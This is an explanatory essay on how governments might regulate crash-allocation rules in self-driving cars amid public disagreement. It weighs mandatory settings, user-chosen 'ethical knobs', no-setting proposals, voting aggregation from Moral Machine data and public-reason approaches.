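# Regulating moral tradeoffs in autonomous systems when citizens disagree

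## The regulatory choice and the three main answers

A self-driving vehicle performs the whole driving task itself, at least on certain roads or in certain conditions. Engineers grade driving automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full), and *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023) describes each level. Levels 3 to 5 meet this definition, although at level 3 the system drives unsupervised only in limited conditions and a person must take over on request.

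Autonomous vehicles will sometimes crash, and occasionally one will be in a situation where every possible manoeuvre harms someone. Its design then determines who is harmed. Governments have begun to write rules about this. A German government commission published ethical guidelines in 2017, and in 2021 Germany became the first country to legislate on the matter. Citizens disagree about what such rules should require. The three main proposals are one rule for every vehicle, rules that differ by region, and settings that each user chooses.

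*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) gives a typical example. A car is approaching a tunnel when a child runs into the road from behind a rock. The car brakes, but braking alone cannot slow it enough for the child to survive. It can stay in the roadway and hit the child, or swerve while braking and hit the tunnel entrance, killing its occupant.

A dilemma situation is one in which every available manoeuvre harms someone. A harm-allocation rule determines who bears harm, or the risk of it, when a machine cannot protect everyone. One such rule is "always protect the occupant". Another is harm minimisation, under which the machine chooses the manoeuvre with the fewest expected deaths and injuries, whoever suffers them. Harm minimisation gives almost no guidance in the tunnel example because there is one life on each side, which is part of why the example divides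 people.

### From reflex to policy

Human drivers already face such situations. In March 2015, a bus driver on Franschhoek Mountain Pass in South Africa swerved to avoid two cyclists on a sharp corner. The bus overturned and three passengers died. According to BBC Science Focus' *Could your self-driving car choose to kill you?*, police talked about prosecuting the driver for culpable homicide. Any court hearing the case would have judged one person's reaction after the event.

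In a self-driving car, as Goodall puts it, coded logic takes over from instinct, and programmers may have written that logic years before the crash. The same code runs in every vehicle of the model, so a programmer's choice works like a policy. Handing control back to a human at the last moment does not solve the problem, because people often react too slowly. Nyholm (2018) makes this point in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* and adds that leaving crashes out of the programming because the cars are safe would be like leaving the lifeboats off the Titanic. Designers also cannot avoid the choice, since a car programmed only to brake in its lane follows a rule that puts the harm on whoever is in that lane.

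If no law sets the rule, the manufacturer does. Dieter Zetsche, then chief executive of Daimler, seems to have agreed. He asked whether a car should sideswipe a mother with a stroller or an 80-year-old, and called such questions "industry issues", road.cc reported. In 2016 Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes, a Daimler brand, told an interviewer at the Paris motor show that the company's self-driving cars would always put their owners first. After an outcry, he retracted the remarks, saying they had been taken out of context. Nyholm, who recounts the episode, suspects that the angriest people did not imagine themselves as future Mercedes owners.

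### Three answers, and a fourth

A **mandatory setting** is a harm-allocation rule that the law fixes for every vehicle. One reason to mandate a setting is that each owner's choice affects everyone else's chances of survival. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019) takes from earlier literature the argument that society may end up worse off if all passengers choose the selfish option than if the law makes them all minimise harm. In Nyholm's summary, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller go further and argue that even self-interested people should want a common setting, because cars that coordinate how they crash give each person a better chance of surviving. A mandate also rules out settings that no society should tolerate. One worry about adjustable ethics settings, which Lin (2014) attacked in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, is that some owners would choose on racist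 grounds. Pedestrians can also reasonably expect the same treatment from every car.

**Regional variation.** Moral views differ from place to place, and a single world rule would impose some populations' views on others. The Moral Machine, an online survey that put swerve-or-stay cases to millions of people, found that countries differ on whether a car should spare the young before the old, and on whether breaking traffic laws should make a person more likely to be hit. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm 2023) highlights both findings. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has argued that the hard questions about self-driving cars concern everyone in a city or society, so that city or society has to agree on the answers. On that view, the people who share the roads should decide, as they already do for speed limits and where pedestrians may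 cross.

**User choice.** A personal setting is a harm-allocation rule that the vehicle's owner or user chooses. In the tunnel case, one of the two lives at stake is the occupant's. Some people would rather die than kill a child and others would not, and it is hard to see why an engineer should decide for them. In Quartz, Jason Millar calls the engineer's decision "paternalism by design" and compares it with healthcare, where professionals also have to recognise the limits of their moral authority. Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues have proposed an "ethical knob" that lets the car's user choose a setting. Choice may also help in assigning blame because, as Nyholm notes, a person who picked the setting is easier to hold responsible for what follows.

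**The law can set a few limits and leave the rest open.** Governments often do this. German law, for instance, forbids a vehicle to weigh lives by personal characteristics such as age, sex or health, but does not state whether it should steer towards the smaller group. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) covers UN, EU, German and British rules and finds many of them similarly general. The UN and EU texts rest on the absence of "unreasonable" risk, and the British act is consistent but generic. The argument for setting only limits is that legislators can often agree on what is intolerable when they cannot agree on what is best. A short list of prohibitions should also outlast changes in technology that would make a detailed formula obsolete. Nyholm suggests a scheme that combines limits with choice, letting owners be more altruistic than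 the law requires if they sincerely wish to. Without such a provision, the manufacturer decides whatever the limits leave open.

### What people disagree about

Some of the disagreement is over values. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) starts from the point that everyone agrees autonomous cars should save lives. But Goodall reports that survey respondents disagree strongly over how much risk a passenger should take on to protect pedestrians. Even harm minimisation, which sounds like a technical standard, has awkward results. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one wears a helmet, minimising harm always means hitting the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Many people find this unfair. Age raises the same difficulty. Goodall cites crash research in which a 70-year-old is three times as likely to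 die as a 20-year-old, so a vehicle that could estimate age and counted only expected deaths would be more likely to steer towards the young.

Other disputes are over facts. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* (2019) argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given the car's limited information and the physics of braking and tyre grip. If that is right, much of the argument about the tunnel case is irrelevant, at least for a vehicle acting alone. Engineers can check much of this claim with test tracks and crash data, but nobody can check the helmet case that way.

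People also disagree about who has the authority to decide, and Nyholm sets out two positions. The Moral Machine researchers hold that ethicists' work "would be useless if citizens were to disagree with their solution", because citizens would then refuse to use the vehicles. The philosopher John Harris replies that life-and-death rules should come from slow legal and moral deliberation, not from gut reactions to cartoon-like vignettes. Two people who both think harm minimisation is right may still disagree about whether a ministry may impose it on a privately owned car. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) reports surveys in which respondents were reluctant to accept government regulation enforcing harm minimisation, and were far less willing to consider buying a car under such regulation.

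Evidence can help settle a dispute over facts, but it is less help with a dispute over values. Two people who accept every number in the helmet example can still disagree about fairness. Societies usually handle such disagreements with a procedure, such as a vote, a court or an expert commission, but people who dispute the authority to decide will dispute the procedure too. Self-interest makes agreement harder, since people may not want to ride in the kind of vehicle they approve of in general. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* saw no easy way to reconcile moral values with self-interest, still less across cultures, though it acknowledged that opinion might shift. Nyholm points out that most people had little real experience of self-driving cars when researchers asked them, and expects attitudes to change as they gain some.

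### The trolley problem

The tunnel case comes from a thought experiment about a runaway tram, and this origin has caused some confusion. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, was writing about abortion, which Britain legalised that year, as Edmonds (2025) notes in *Thought experiment 10*. The doctrine in Foot's title holds that a person may sometimes bring about, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to intend. Foot tested it on two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from a track with five workmen to a track with one. In the second, a judge can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases one death would save five people, yet most people would have the driver steer towards the one workman and are appalled by the idea of the judge framing the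 innocent man.

Foot once thought the doctrine explained the difference, but she came to prefer another account, in which the duty not to injure people (a negative duty) is generally stricter than the duty to help them (a positive duty). The driver will injure someone either way and should do the least injury possible, whereas the judge would injure one person to help five.

*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) describes a case that this account does not fit. The driver has fainted, and a bystander can throw a switch to turn the trolley. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody and only lets five people die, so on Foot's account the bystander should not throw the switch. Thomson thought the bystander may still throw it. But a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor to supply organs to five dying patients. Thomson used "the trolley problem" to name the task of explaining why the bystander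 may act when the surgeon may not.

Both philosophers, then, took the verdicts on their cases largely as given and looked for the principle behind them. A regulator has no agreed verdict to start from and must write a rule in advance, for a whole class of situations and for victims nobody can yet identify. The rule will also bind people who think it wrong. Himmelreich (2018) similarly objects in *Never Mind the Trolley* that trolley cases prompt a moral answer when the situation calls for a political one. Nyholm and Smids point out in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* that trolley cases also strip away all but a few considerations, set legal and moral responsibility aside, and assume that everyone knows what each action will cause. Foot recognized that this last assumption is unrealistic, remarking that in real life the man on the narrow track might find a foothold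 and survive.

The cases still have some value. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that being unrealistic doesn't by itself discredit a case. A critic has to show which difference between the imagined case and the real one makes the inference fail. Goodall uses the cases as stress tests, and the helmet example is a fair illustration of what such a test can reveal.

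### Rare crashes and ordinary driving

A more practical objection is that dilemma situations hardly ever happen, and that a vehicle's software could not identify one with certainty because it works with estimates. In an example of Goodall's, the software might assign a 90% probability to a pedestrian being on the pavement ahead, 70% to her running into the road and 98% to the blind spot being clear. Himmelreich adds that the tunnel case may be close to self-contradictory in engineering terms, because the crash must be unavoidable while the car keeps enough control to determine who is hit. The car may have that control at low speed, but hitting the wall would then probably injure the passenger rather than kill them. If the car is going fast enough to kill the passenger, it has probably lost that control.

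The rarity of trolley cases is the weaker part of this argument. The Freewheeling blog post *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* uses an estimate of 12 trillion miles driven worldwide each year and assumes, without measurements, one trolley case per 12 billion miles. That would still mean about 1,000 cases a year. Despite doubts about control, Himmelreich also rejects the argument from rarity, because rare cases will eventually occur and the car needs some programming for them.

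The better reply is that the same question comes up on every trip, in a milder form. A car's speed past a row of parked cars, the gap it leaves beside a cyclist and its distance from the vehicle in front all carry some chance of a crash. They also affect how that chance is divided among the people nearby, which is called risk distribution. In the test scenarios of *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), a planner that counted only its own vehicle's risk drove the same way however much danger others were in.

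Goodall takes an example from a patent. A vehicle in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To maximise overall safety, it moves away from the truck and closer to the car, presumably because a collision with the car would be less severe. Each adjustment is tiny and probably legal, but over millions of miles truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, who never agreed to the arrangement. Goodall thinks the public might accept it if the way the software apportions risk were transparent and coherently justified.

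## One rule for everyone or settings chosen by users: the theoretical case

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller base their case for a mandatory setting on citizens' self-interest, so it does not require citizens to agree about morality. They claim that personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if all act selfishly than if all cooperate.

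### A prisoner's dilemma on the road

In a hypothetical population of one million, for example, each person is a vehicle occupant as often as a pedestrian. Each year there are 100 dilemmas in which a car must kill either its one occupant or three pedestrians. If every car minimises harm, 100 occupants die, so each person's risk of dying this way is 1 in 10,000 a year. If every car protects its occupant, 300 pedestrians die and each person's risk is 3 in 10,000.

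Now suppose one person chooses differently from everyone else. A lone self-protector among minimisers has practically no risk, because their own car protects them when they ride and other people's cars protect them when they walk. A lone minimiser among self-protectors has a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 from their own car and 3 in 10,000 from everyone else's. The table gives a person's yearly risk in units of 1 in 10,000.

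| The person's own car | All other cars minimise harm | All other cars protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises harm | 1 | 4 |
| Protects its occupant | 0 | 3 |

Switching to self-protection lowers a person's own risk by 1 unit, whatever the other cars do. It also adds a total of 3 units of risk to other people, but this is spread across a million people, so nobody notices. When everyone reasons this way, each person's risk rises from 1 unit to 3.

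Gogoll and Müller use a smaller example, which Pan (2022) summarises in *Autonomous cars*. Three people travel in two cars, and each person is equally likely to be in either car. One person dies if the cars minimise harm, but an average of 1.5 die under selfish settings, presumably because the car that decides the outcome is equally likely to be the emptier or the fuller one.

Not everyone is selfish, but according to Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gogoll and Müller argue that people who begin with a moral setting will realise that selfish drivers are taking advantage of them and will switch too. This is the shakier step in the argument because it predicts how people will react. In the example, a person who gives a stranger's life more than a third of the weight of their own would keep the harm-minimising setting even if others chose to protect themselves, since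 it saves three strangers for every occupant it kills. There may not be many such people. Bracanović cites a poll in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves, and surveys find that people want others to buy harm-minimising cars but prefer a protective one for themselves.

Gogoll and Müller conclude that only the state can resolve the prisoner's dilemma that arises when users choose their own settings. They suggest an industry standard that binds manufacturers directly and requires cars to minimise harm for everyone affected.

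Self-interest does not obviously lead to that rule, though. Derek Leben also asks what self-interested people would choose, but imagines them behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing which person in the crash they will be. He concludes that vehicles should protect whoever would fare worst. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, construct a case in which the two rules conflict. A car can go straight, with a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1.8, so a car that minimises harm goes straight. Leben's rule makes it swerve, because then nobody faces a risk above 60%. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive. Someone equally likely to be any of the four people has a 22.5% chance of dying if the car goes straight and 45% if it swerves, which supports their view. But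 that calculation, like the table, depends on everyone being equally likely to end up in each position.

### When some people drive and others walk

People are not equally likely to end up in each position. Suppose that half of the million spend 90% of their time on the road in vehicles, and the other half spend 90% of it on foot. Suppose also that a person's chance of being the occupant or a pedestrian in a dilemma situation is proportional to the time they spend in that role. The 100 dilemma situations and the totals of 100 or 300 deaths stay the same, but the two groups now face different risks of dying.

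| Yearly risk, in units of 1 in 10,000 | All cars minimise harm | All cars protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| People who mostly drive | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| People who mostly walk | 0.2 | 5.4 |

The drivers are now three times safer when all cars protect their occupants than under the mandate. They are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because they prefer the outcome that the mandate is supposed to prevent. With these numbers, people gain from all cars protecting their occupants only if they spend more than 75% of their road time in a vehicle. Commuters, children and people who cannot afford a car fall on different sides of that threshold.

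A mandate might still be right, since it saves 200 lives a year in either version. But saving more lives is a moral reason, and the mandate requires drivers to accept extra risk for the sake of pedestrians. The regulator therefore still faces the disagreement that Gogoll and Müller hoped to bypass.

Nyholm objects to the strategy itself. After a fatal crash, people will want to know which moral value or principle justified what the car did, and an appeal to everyone's prior self-interest does not give them one. Nyholm also reports an objection by Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White, who argue that people's rights should depend partly on how involved they are in a risky traffic situation. A count of expected deaths does not reflect the difference between someone who stepped into the road and someone sitting outside a café.

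The prisoner's dilemma argument also gives no reason to mandate anything in the tunnel case, where one life is at stake on each side. A hundred such cases kill 100 people whichever way the cars behave, and if everyone is equally exposed, each person's risk is 1 in 10,000 either way.

### The owner's authority

Jason Millar's argument for user choice starts with the tunnel case. In *An ethical dilemma* (Robohub, 2014), Millar describes it as an end-of-life decision for the person in the car. He argues that it has no correct answer, so a designer who picks one for all cars can only pick arbitrarily. He compares the case to healthcare, where patients generally make such decisions themselves. A person with cancer decides whether to have chemotherapy, and a dying person decides whether doctors should attempt resuscitation. Staff respect the decision and work around it within reason, even if they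 would have chosen differently.

Millar expects people to differ. A very old driver might always choose to die for a child, many people might choose not to swerve, and a committed animal lover might steer into a wall to spare a deer. Millar regards all of these choices as reasonable, and thinks people preserve their autonomy by making the choice themselves, whatever they choose. In *Proxy Prudence*, Millar adds that a robot can in some settings act as a person's "moral proxy", much as a relative may speak for an unconscious patient. A proxy ought to carry out the wishes of the person it represents.

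Millar accepts that a car cannot consult its user about every possible crash, and that trying to do so would delay a technology that could save many lives. Doctors face the same problem, and they handle it by seeking explicit consent for serious interventions and presuming consent for minor ones. Designers would likewise have to work out which choices are serious enough to put to the user.

Even Bracanović, who opposes personal settings, accepts that a mandate would suspend people's own ethical judgment in life-and-death situations, where they may need it most.

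### How the ethical knob works

In its simple form, the ethical knob of Contissa and colleagues has three positions. On "altruistic", the car always sacrifices its passengers to save others. On "egoistic", it always saves its passengers. On "impartial", it counts all lives equally and minimises deaths, using a default or a random choice if the numbers are equal. The user can turn the knob before any trip, for instance when a child is on board.

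Much of the case for the knob is legal. A human driver who stays on course and kills pedestrians to avoid dying may be able to plead necessity. The details vary by country, but this defence generally requires a present danger of serious bodily harm that the person did not cause and could not otherwise avoid, and a proportionate response. A programmer is in no danger, so the same defence is doubtful. Contissa and colleagues think that programming a car to kill several pedestrians rather than its one passenger would be unjustifiable in any jurisdiction. If the passenger sets the knob, however, the person whose life is at stake makes the choice, and the defence may apply again.

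When the passenger is safe and the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, the knob has no effect and the car must minimise deaths. A human driver in that situation could say that staying on course only let people die, whereas swerving would have killed someone. Contissa and colleagues do not extend that excuse to a choice made in advance. The necessity defence removes criminal liability, but the passenger might still owe compensation.

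The outcomes of real crashes are uncertain, so the full version is a continuous dial. The user sets a weight *x* between 0 and 1 for the passenger's life, and a third party's life gets the weight 1 − *x*. For each manoeuvre, the car multiplies the weight of the person at risk by that person's chance of dying, and performs the manoeuvre with the lower result.

At *x* = 0.6, the passenger's life counts one and a half times as much as a stranger's. Suppose that swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and going straight has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying is only 70%, going straight scores 0.28 and the car stays on course, although an impartial car would still swerve. The scores also rise with the number of people at risk. With four passengers,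 two pedestrians and the original probabilities, swerving scores 1.2 and going straight scores 0.72, so the car goes straight.

The most selfish settings on the dial are the problem. At *x* = 0.95, a car will kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% chance of death. If the user values their own life 99 times as much as a stranger's, the car will do the same to avoid a 2% chance, even though swerving would most probably have killed nobody. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the necessity defence would cover such cases. They leave it to regulators and courts to decide how much selfishness is legal.

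A legal cap could do more than they suggest. By their formula, a car facing certain deaths in a one-against-three case saves its occupant only if the dial is above 0.75. If the law capped the dial at 0.6, all 100 cars in the earlier example would behave like harm minimisers, whatever their owners had chosen, and the prisoner's dilemma would disappear. Owners would still decide the tunnel case, where the numbers are equal. When outcomes are uncertain, though, a car set at 0.6 sometimes goes straight when an impartial one would swerve. People who mostly drive would have the same reason to resist a cap as they have to resist a full mandate. Still, a cap comes close to what Gogoll and Müller's arguments support, and to what Millar's support.

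Insurance could also discourage selfish settings. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for them because they raise the risk to third parties. In the earlier example, a selfish setting spares its owner 1 unit of risk and adds 3 units for other people. A premium that made the owner pay for those 3 units would give many people a reason to choose a less selfish setting. But rich owners could then buy priority over pedestrians, which many citizens would find worse than the original problem.

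### Premeditation and blame

In *Here's a Terrible Idea*, Patrick Lin objects that harm resulting from the owner's setting is premeditated. An owner who told the car months earlier to put its occupant first has foreseen that someone else may die as a result and has arranged for it, whereas a driver who swerves by reflex has planned nothing. The law usually treats premeditated harm much more severely than a panicked reaction. The knob is legally attractive because it puts the user back in the position of an endangered driver. Lin's objection challenges that comparison, since the user sets the knob before the danger is present.

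Lin also objects that a setting lets the manufacturer pass a hard decision, and the blame for it, to the customer. Tuffley (2014), in *Self-driving cars need 'adjustable ethics' set by owners*, counts this transfer as an advantage. A carmaker that installs a "do least harm" instruction takes on liability when the car sacrifices someone, and it can manage that risk by letting users choose. But Tuffley admits that a court could fault the maker for offering the choice at all. If the transfer succeeded, the user would be solely responsible, whether or not they had a well-considered code of ethics. Contissa and colleagues agree with Lin that if a knob permits an illegal setting, its designer is liable along with the passenger.

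According to Tuffley, Lin instead proposes that carmakers write a code of ethics for their vehicles, with governments regulating if that proves inadequate. Regulation could cap the makers' liability, much as American law protects vaccine manufacturers because vaccination is in the public interest.

The premeditation objection is a weaker argument for a mandate than it looks, because a legislature or an engineer who writes the rule also decides in advance who will be harmed. Owner choice raises a special problem because an owner may plan a stranger's death for their own benefit. An owner who picks the altruistic setting is also planning a death, but mainly their own, which is hard to see as a wrong to anyone else. So the objection counts against selfish settings much more than against owner choice in general.

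### Bystanders who never agreed

The same asymmetry weakens the comparison with medicine, where a doctor would not accept one patient's consent on behalf of another. A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only their own life, whereas an occupant who chooses self-protection also decides what happens to the child in the road.

Bracanović puts this in terms of Kant's principle that nobody may use another person merely as a means. Using people is often harmless. A customer uses a courier to get a pizza, the courier uses the customer to earn a wage, and each can presume the other agrees. But nobody can presume the courier would agree to let the customer's car run him over so that it doesn't hit the back of a truck.

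A defender of user choice could answer that everyone gets the same privilege in turn, since pedestrians also ride in cars at other times. But this assumes, as the prisoner's dilemma did, that everyone is equally exposed to the risk, and someone who always walks never gets a turn. Millar's argument therefore supports letting users choose settings more generous than the law requires much better than it supports letting them choose less generous ones. Even a more generous setting raises the question of whether other people in the car have consented to it.

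### No setting at all

Bracanović thinks that mandatory settings also wrong people, and presents the choice as a trilemma between personal settings, mandatory settings and no ethics settings. Bracanović defends the third as the only acceptable option. Vehicles would then have no pre-programmed rules for choosing one human life over another.

Bracanović opposes a mandate because if an owner may not use a pedestrian merely as a means, the state may not either, even if a majority votes for it. For people who care mainly about consequences, Bracanović also compares a mandate to the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery", in which a computer picks healthy people at random to die so that their organs can save two or more others. More people survive overall, but most people find the scheme terrifying. Bracanović argues that a mandate would cause similar dread because it would kill someone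 merely for being outnumbered at a particular crossing on a particular day. A version that also considered age, health or criminal records would frighten people more.

Whether people would feel this dread is an empirical question, and Bracanović says the aim was to draw a conceptual parallel, not to answer that question. The parallel is close when a car swerves into somebody on the pavement who was in no danger, but less close when the occupant dies, because the occupant's own vehicle brought the danger.

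Bracanović concedes that a mandate would save the most lives, but ranks cars without settings second, ahead of personal settings, and thinks avoiding the moral damage justifies the extra deaths. The ranking does not always hold. If a car without a setting brakes in its lane, then in the example of one occupant against three pedestrians it kills the three pedestrians, as a selfish car does. It does better than a selfish car only in other cases, such as when a truck blocks the road and the selfish car would escape by mounting a crowded pavement. Bracanović offers no data on which kind of case is more common.

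A vehicle also probably cannot lack a setting in the sense that matters to a regulator. It can lack any rule that compares people, which is all that Bracanović's definition requires. But a car that only brakes in its lane still follows a harm-allocation rule, and Krügel argues that "hitting the brakes" does not avoid the ethical questions of ordinary traffic either. A car whose software learned to drive from examples may contain no written rule for crashes, but it still exposes some people to more risk than others.

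Bracanović's proposal would need a law to enforce it, because some manufacturers would sell cars with settings if they were free to. That law would in effect be a mandatory setting, with "brake and stay in lane" in place of "minimise harm". Unlike Gogoll and Müller's mandatory setting, it would never have the car weigh one person against another, a difference many people care about. But in the example with equal exposure, everyone would face a yearly risk of 3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

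## Choosing a common rule when citizens disagree: voting, public reason and reflection

A government that wants one rule for every vehicle has to choose between candidates such as "minimise harm" and "brake and stay in lane", and many citizens will think its choice wrong. To be legitimate, the choice has to give those citizens some reason to accept a rule they would not have picked. The simplest proposal is to count opinions. Others are to limit the reasons that can justify a law, to test public opinion against moral theories, or to find a compromise between the theories.

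### Learning a vote from millions of answers

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a four-step system by which a car could put a dilemma to a vote. Ethicists have argued over principles for centuries without agreeing, so the paper proposes using society's combined opinions instead.

1. People compare pairs of outcomes. The data came from the Moral Machine and covered 1,303,778 people and 18,254,285 comparisons, about 14 per person.
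2. A program estimates a set of weights for each person. It describes every outcome by 23 features, such as whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many of them are girls, male athletes or dogs. A person's score for an outcome is the weighted sum of its features plus some random noise, because people do not answer consistently. The program looks for the weights that best explain the person's answers.
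3. The program averages everyone's weights into a single set.
4. In a dilemma situation, the car scores each available option with the average weights and takes the one with the highest score.

The averaging happens in advance because a car has only a split second to decide. Noothigattu and colleagues checked how much this shortcut changes the outcome by comparing it on 3,000 test dilemmas with a Borda count, a vote in which an option earns more points the higher each voter ranks it. The two methods agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. This tests only the averaging, and the weights may still describe people badly. In a simulation with known preferences, the method picked the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100. Moral Machine users made about 14 each. The paper cites later work that eases this problem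 by assuming that people's weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help estimate each person's weights.

It also concedes that the choice of features is contentious. The data include gender and profession, which arguably should not decide who lives, and leave out probabilities and degrees of injury. However, the vote is used only when the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it, so a legal ban on ranking people by sex would override the vote.

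Averaging can also shut out a minority, a concern discussed in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). Suppose 60% of respondents give a weight of +1 to protecting the occupant and 40% give it −1. The average is +0.2, so the car protects the occupant in every otherwise equal case, and the 40% never get their way. If the program instead gives the 40% a weight of −2, the average becomes −0.2 and the 40% always get their way. In this model, a larger weight means that a person answered more consistently, not necessarily that they care more.

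### Majorities that go in circles

The averaged system can always rank the options because it gives each one a single score, but a majority vote cannot always do so, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. For example, an electorate might be choosing between harm minimisation, bystander protection (the car spares people outside it, even if this harms its occupants) and staying in lane.

| Share of citizens | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
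|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Harm minimisation | Bystander protection | Staying in lane |
| 33% | Bystander protection | Staying in lane | Harm minimisation |
| 32% | Staying in lane | Harm minimisation | Bystander protection |

Harm minimisation beats bystander protection by 67% to 33%. Bystander protection beats staying in lane by 68% to 32%. But staying in lane beats harm minimisation by 65% to 35%. Whichever rule the government adopts, there is another rule that about two thirds of citizens prefer.

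If a parliament votes on the three rules in pairs, the result depends on the order of the votes, so whoever sets the agenda chooses the rule. If the first vote is between harm minimisation and bystander protection, the winner then loses to staying in lane. If the first vote is between bystander protection and staying in lane, harm minimisation wins in the end, and if it is between staying in lane and harm minimisation, bystander protection does.

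Voting methods that always produce a winner can produce different ones. With these shares, harm minimisation wins on first choices, wins a runoff after staying in lane is eliminated, and narrowly wins a Borda count. If 2% of citizens moved from the harm-minimisation group to the bystander-protection group, bystander protection would win on first choices and on the Borda count, but harm minimisation would still win the runoff.

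Noothigattu and colleagues prove that in their system all the common voting methods agree on a winner. The proof works because averaging has already replaced the population's views with one typical view and some random variation around it. An electorate of three opposed blocs does not fit that description. The researchers consider keeping several models instead of one, which might be more accurate, but note that their framework would then no longer apply. Real opinion may not divide as it does in the example, which needs three groups of similar size. If more than half of citizens had the same first choice, there would be no cycle.

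### Decisions that come before the vote

Even when majority preferences don't form cycles, someone has to set up the vote. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, lists three things designers must settle first: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Designers can't use the process itself to settle these questions, because it depends on the answers. Women in the United States, for example, first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

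Standing matters on the road because many of the people at risk have no vote. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and children walk and cycle. Baum gives the example of speed. One study found that per-mile energy efficiency varied by 13% depending on how designers had programmed an autonomous vehicle, so people who will live with the pollution also have an interest in the setting. On this analysis, a personal setting is also a voting system in which only the occupants have standing.

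People's views can look different depending on how they are measured. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from this person's driving will go fast, while one that learns from a questionnaire will save energy, and either could be defended as following the person's real view. Crash rules have the same problem, since many people approve of cars that minimise harm but would rather buy one that protects its occupants. A regulator who asks people what all cars should do will therefore report a different public opinion from one who studies sales.

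Letting voters say how strongly they feel could break the cycle above if one group felt intensely enough, but it requires comparing the strength of different people's convictions. Some people hold what psychologists call protected values, which they refuse to trade against anything. If one citizen holds that a car must never swerve into a bystander and another that it must never sacrifice a child, both views have in effect infinite weight, and capping the weights would misrepresent both citizens.

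Baum also points out that election results can depend on how officials draw the districts. This complicates letting each region vote on its own rule, which overrules fewer people if those who agree live near each other. A group can be a minority in its country but a majority in its city, so someone has to decide whether the country or the city counts as the region.

One defence of voting is that crowds are wise. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) looks for methods whose results come close to an approximate ethical truth, with brake failure in an autonomous car as one application. Baum objects to the wisdom argument because calling results "better" requires a standard that does not come from the vote, and voting was supposed to make such a standard unnecessary. The remaining argument is that fairness requires giving people a say in what affects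 them. Baum thinks this argument still holds, but less strongly, because designers still impose their own views about who votes and how.

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) similarly argues that collecting opinions only moves the moral choices elsewhere, often to where they are harder to see. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Seth Baum, 2024) warns that people could manipulate a society's values to bias the machines that learn from them. An open online survey would be easy to manipulate in this way.

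A legislature can still vote on a crash rule, as it does on other issues. But a survey majority is a weak justification for mandating one, particularly when different wording or another voting method would have produced a different majority.

### Reasons that everyone can accept

Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, focus on the reasons behind a rule rather than the number of people who support it. They start from what the philosopher John Rawls called reasonable pluralism, the idea that reasonable people in a free society will always hold incompatible religions and moral philosophies. A law that affects the right to life must therefore be justifiable to all of them. It has to rest on an overlapping consensus, meaning commitments that citizens share even if they hold them for different reasons, and not on utilitarian, Catholic or Kantian ethics alone. A utilitarian,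 for instance, could support a strict legal duty not to treat people as objects because they believe such a duty makes people better off in the long run.

The method has four rules. Researchers first use sociology, surveys and existing law to find out which relevant commitments citizens share. They then try to fit these commitments into a coherent system, dealing with conflicts such as that between a right to mobility and a right not to have others endanger one's health. They may revise any commitment along the way. Finally, they compare the resulting systems and adopt the most plausible. A crash rule is justified if it belongs to that system.

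A political bargain would be simpler, and Himmelreich, who calls for a compromise, seems to have something like this in mind. Brändle and Schmidt object that a mere compromise lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. They think that rules about fundamental rights, and the engineers who have to build to them, need more stability than that.

Brändle and Schmidt leave each society to decide which rules would pass, but a rough test is possible. Ranking people by sex or ethnicity fails because those ranked lower have no reason to accept it. "Always protect the occupant" also does badly, since "it is my car" gives a pedestrian no reason to accept the rule. Brändle and Schmidt mention the argument that the car user creates the danger by moving a heavy object at speed, so it would be unfair to put most of the added risk on a cyclist. This gives some support to protecting bystanders,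 although an occupant could object to dying for someone who ran into the road without looking.

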